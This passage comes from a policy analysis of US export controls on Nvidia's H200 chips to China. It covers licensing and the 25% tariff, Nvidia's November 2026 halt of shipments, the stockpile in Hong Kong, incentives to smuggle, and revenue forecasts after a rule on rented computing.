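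It is less clear that the US controls caused this. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it later limited imports that Washington was willing to allow. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, said China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The controls probably made that policy easier to justify by showing that the United States could cut off supplies, but lifting the controls has not brought the market back.

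### Chips the United States allows China to buy

The H200 provided a direct test. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory, so it far exceeds the limits BIS set in 2023. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and BIS began reviewing applications individually in January 2026. The US government approved ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters article.

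TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States before going to China so that the US government can collect a 25% tariff. The administration therefore earns money from sales it had treated as a security risk until a few months earlier. Supporters can argue that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and that each sale kept a Chinese customer from turning to Huawei. Opponents hold that the existence of a newer chip does not make the H200 safe to sell, because it can still train advanced models.

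On July 14, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In August, China let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent. James reports that each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

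Nvidia told investors that month that its forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data center chips in China. In that quarter, which ended on October 25, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family there, about 2% of its total revenue. Without those sales, its revenue would have been $113.4 billion, above the $108 billion it had forecast.

Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November, said on November 17 that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to ship more. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. US policy still allowed companies to apply for licenses, so the halt was Nvidia's decision and not the result of a new US ban.

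Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $34,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $20 billion, more than eight times the sales Kress reported for the quarter, and exports before July had been minimal. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned many of the chips, or the figure may be too high.

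### Legal chips and the incentive to smuggle

If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate. Releasing them would give Chinese developers a large legal supply and should reduce demand for smuggled H100s and H200s. Smuggling surged after BIS restricted the H20, which supports that expectation.

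But a legal chip has to be attractive to buyers to have this effect. The H200 can't replace a smuggled Blackwell chip for a developer who wants the fastest hardware. The 25% tariff also raises the H200's price. If Nvidia passed on all of it, a $34,000 chip would cost $42,500, while a smuggler charging a 10% premium would ask $37,400. CNAS found only small premiums in 2024, so a smuggler might well be able to undercut the official channel.

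Beijing's limits create a second reason to smuggle. A Chinese company with an American license but no Chinese import permit might try to bring its chips in from Hong Kong anyway. That would break China's rules and possibly the terms of the American license. No such case is publicly known, but merchants already know the route across the border to Shenzhen.

The import limits also give Chinese companies a reason to keep computing power in third countries. A company that must leave most of its licensed H200s outside the mainland needs a data center for them, perhaps in Malaysia or the Gulf. Permitted sales can therefore reduce re-shipment to China while increasing the amount of Chinese computing that officials elsewhere must track.

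### The forecasts for 2027

The November 2026 rule on rented computing has revived the argument about revenue. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is much more than any revenue Nvidia has lost through the Middle East requirement. Most of the loss would come from foreign data centers that buy its chips to serve Chinese customers.

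Nvidia again expects other buyers to take the chips. The day after the administration issued the rule, the company raised its revenue growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 from 70% to 75%. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia also expected $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter. With the three quarters already reported, that would bring revenue to about $424 billion this fiscal year and, with 75% growth, about $741 billion the next. Even the upper end of the Jefferies estimate would be about 8% of that total.

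Kress's explanation was a backlog of demand for newer chips such as Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia made the same argument in 2023, and it has been right so far. But Nvidia now has to sell about eight times as much each quarter to keep up with its factories' output, so it needs many more waiting customers than it did then.

The amount of business at risk depends on how much of Nvidia's revenue already comes from Chinese demand outside China. Critics put this share at up to 20%, which would be about $23 billion in the latest quarter, nearly ten times Nvidia's direct sales of licensed chips to China. Technopolis News gives no calculation for the 20% figure. It mentions that Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary had $104 billion in revenue in 2025, but like the billing data, a subsidiary's revenue does not show who uses the chips.

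There is stronger evidence that some such demand exists. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell systems. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, said the training may have taken place in data centers outside China. Those data centers could now turn to rival chipmakers to keep large Chinese customers. AMD's advanced chips fall under the same rule, so the data centers would need Huawei or another Chinese supplier with chips to spare. The loss of customers that Nvidia warned about in its 2023 filings could then happen in Southeast Asia.
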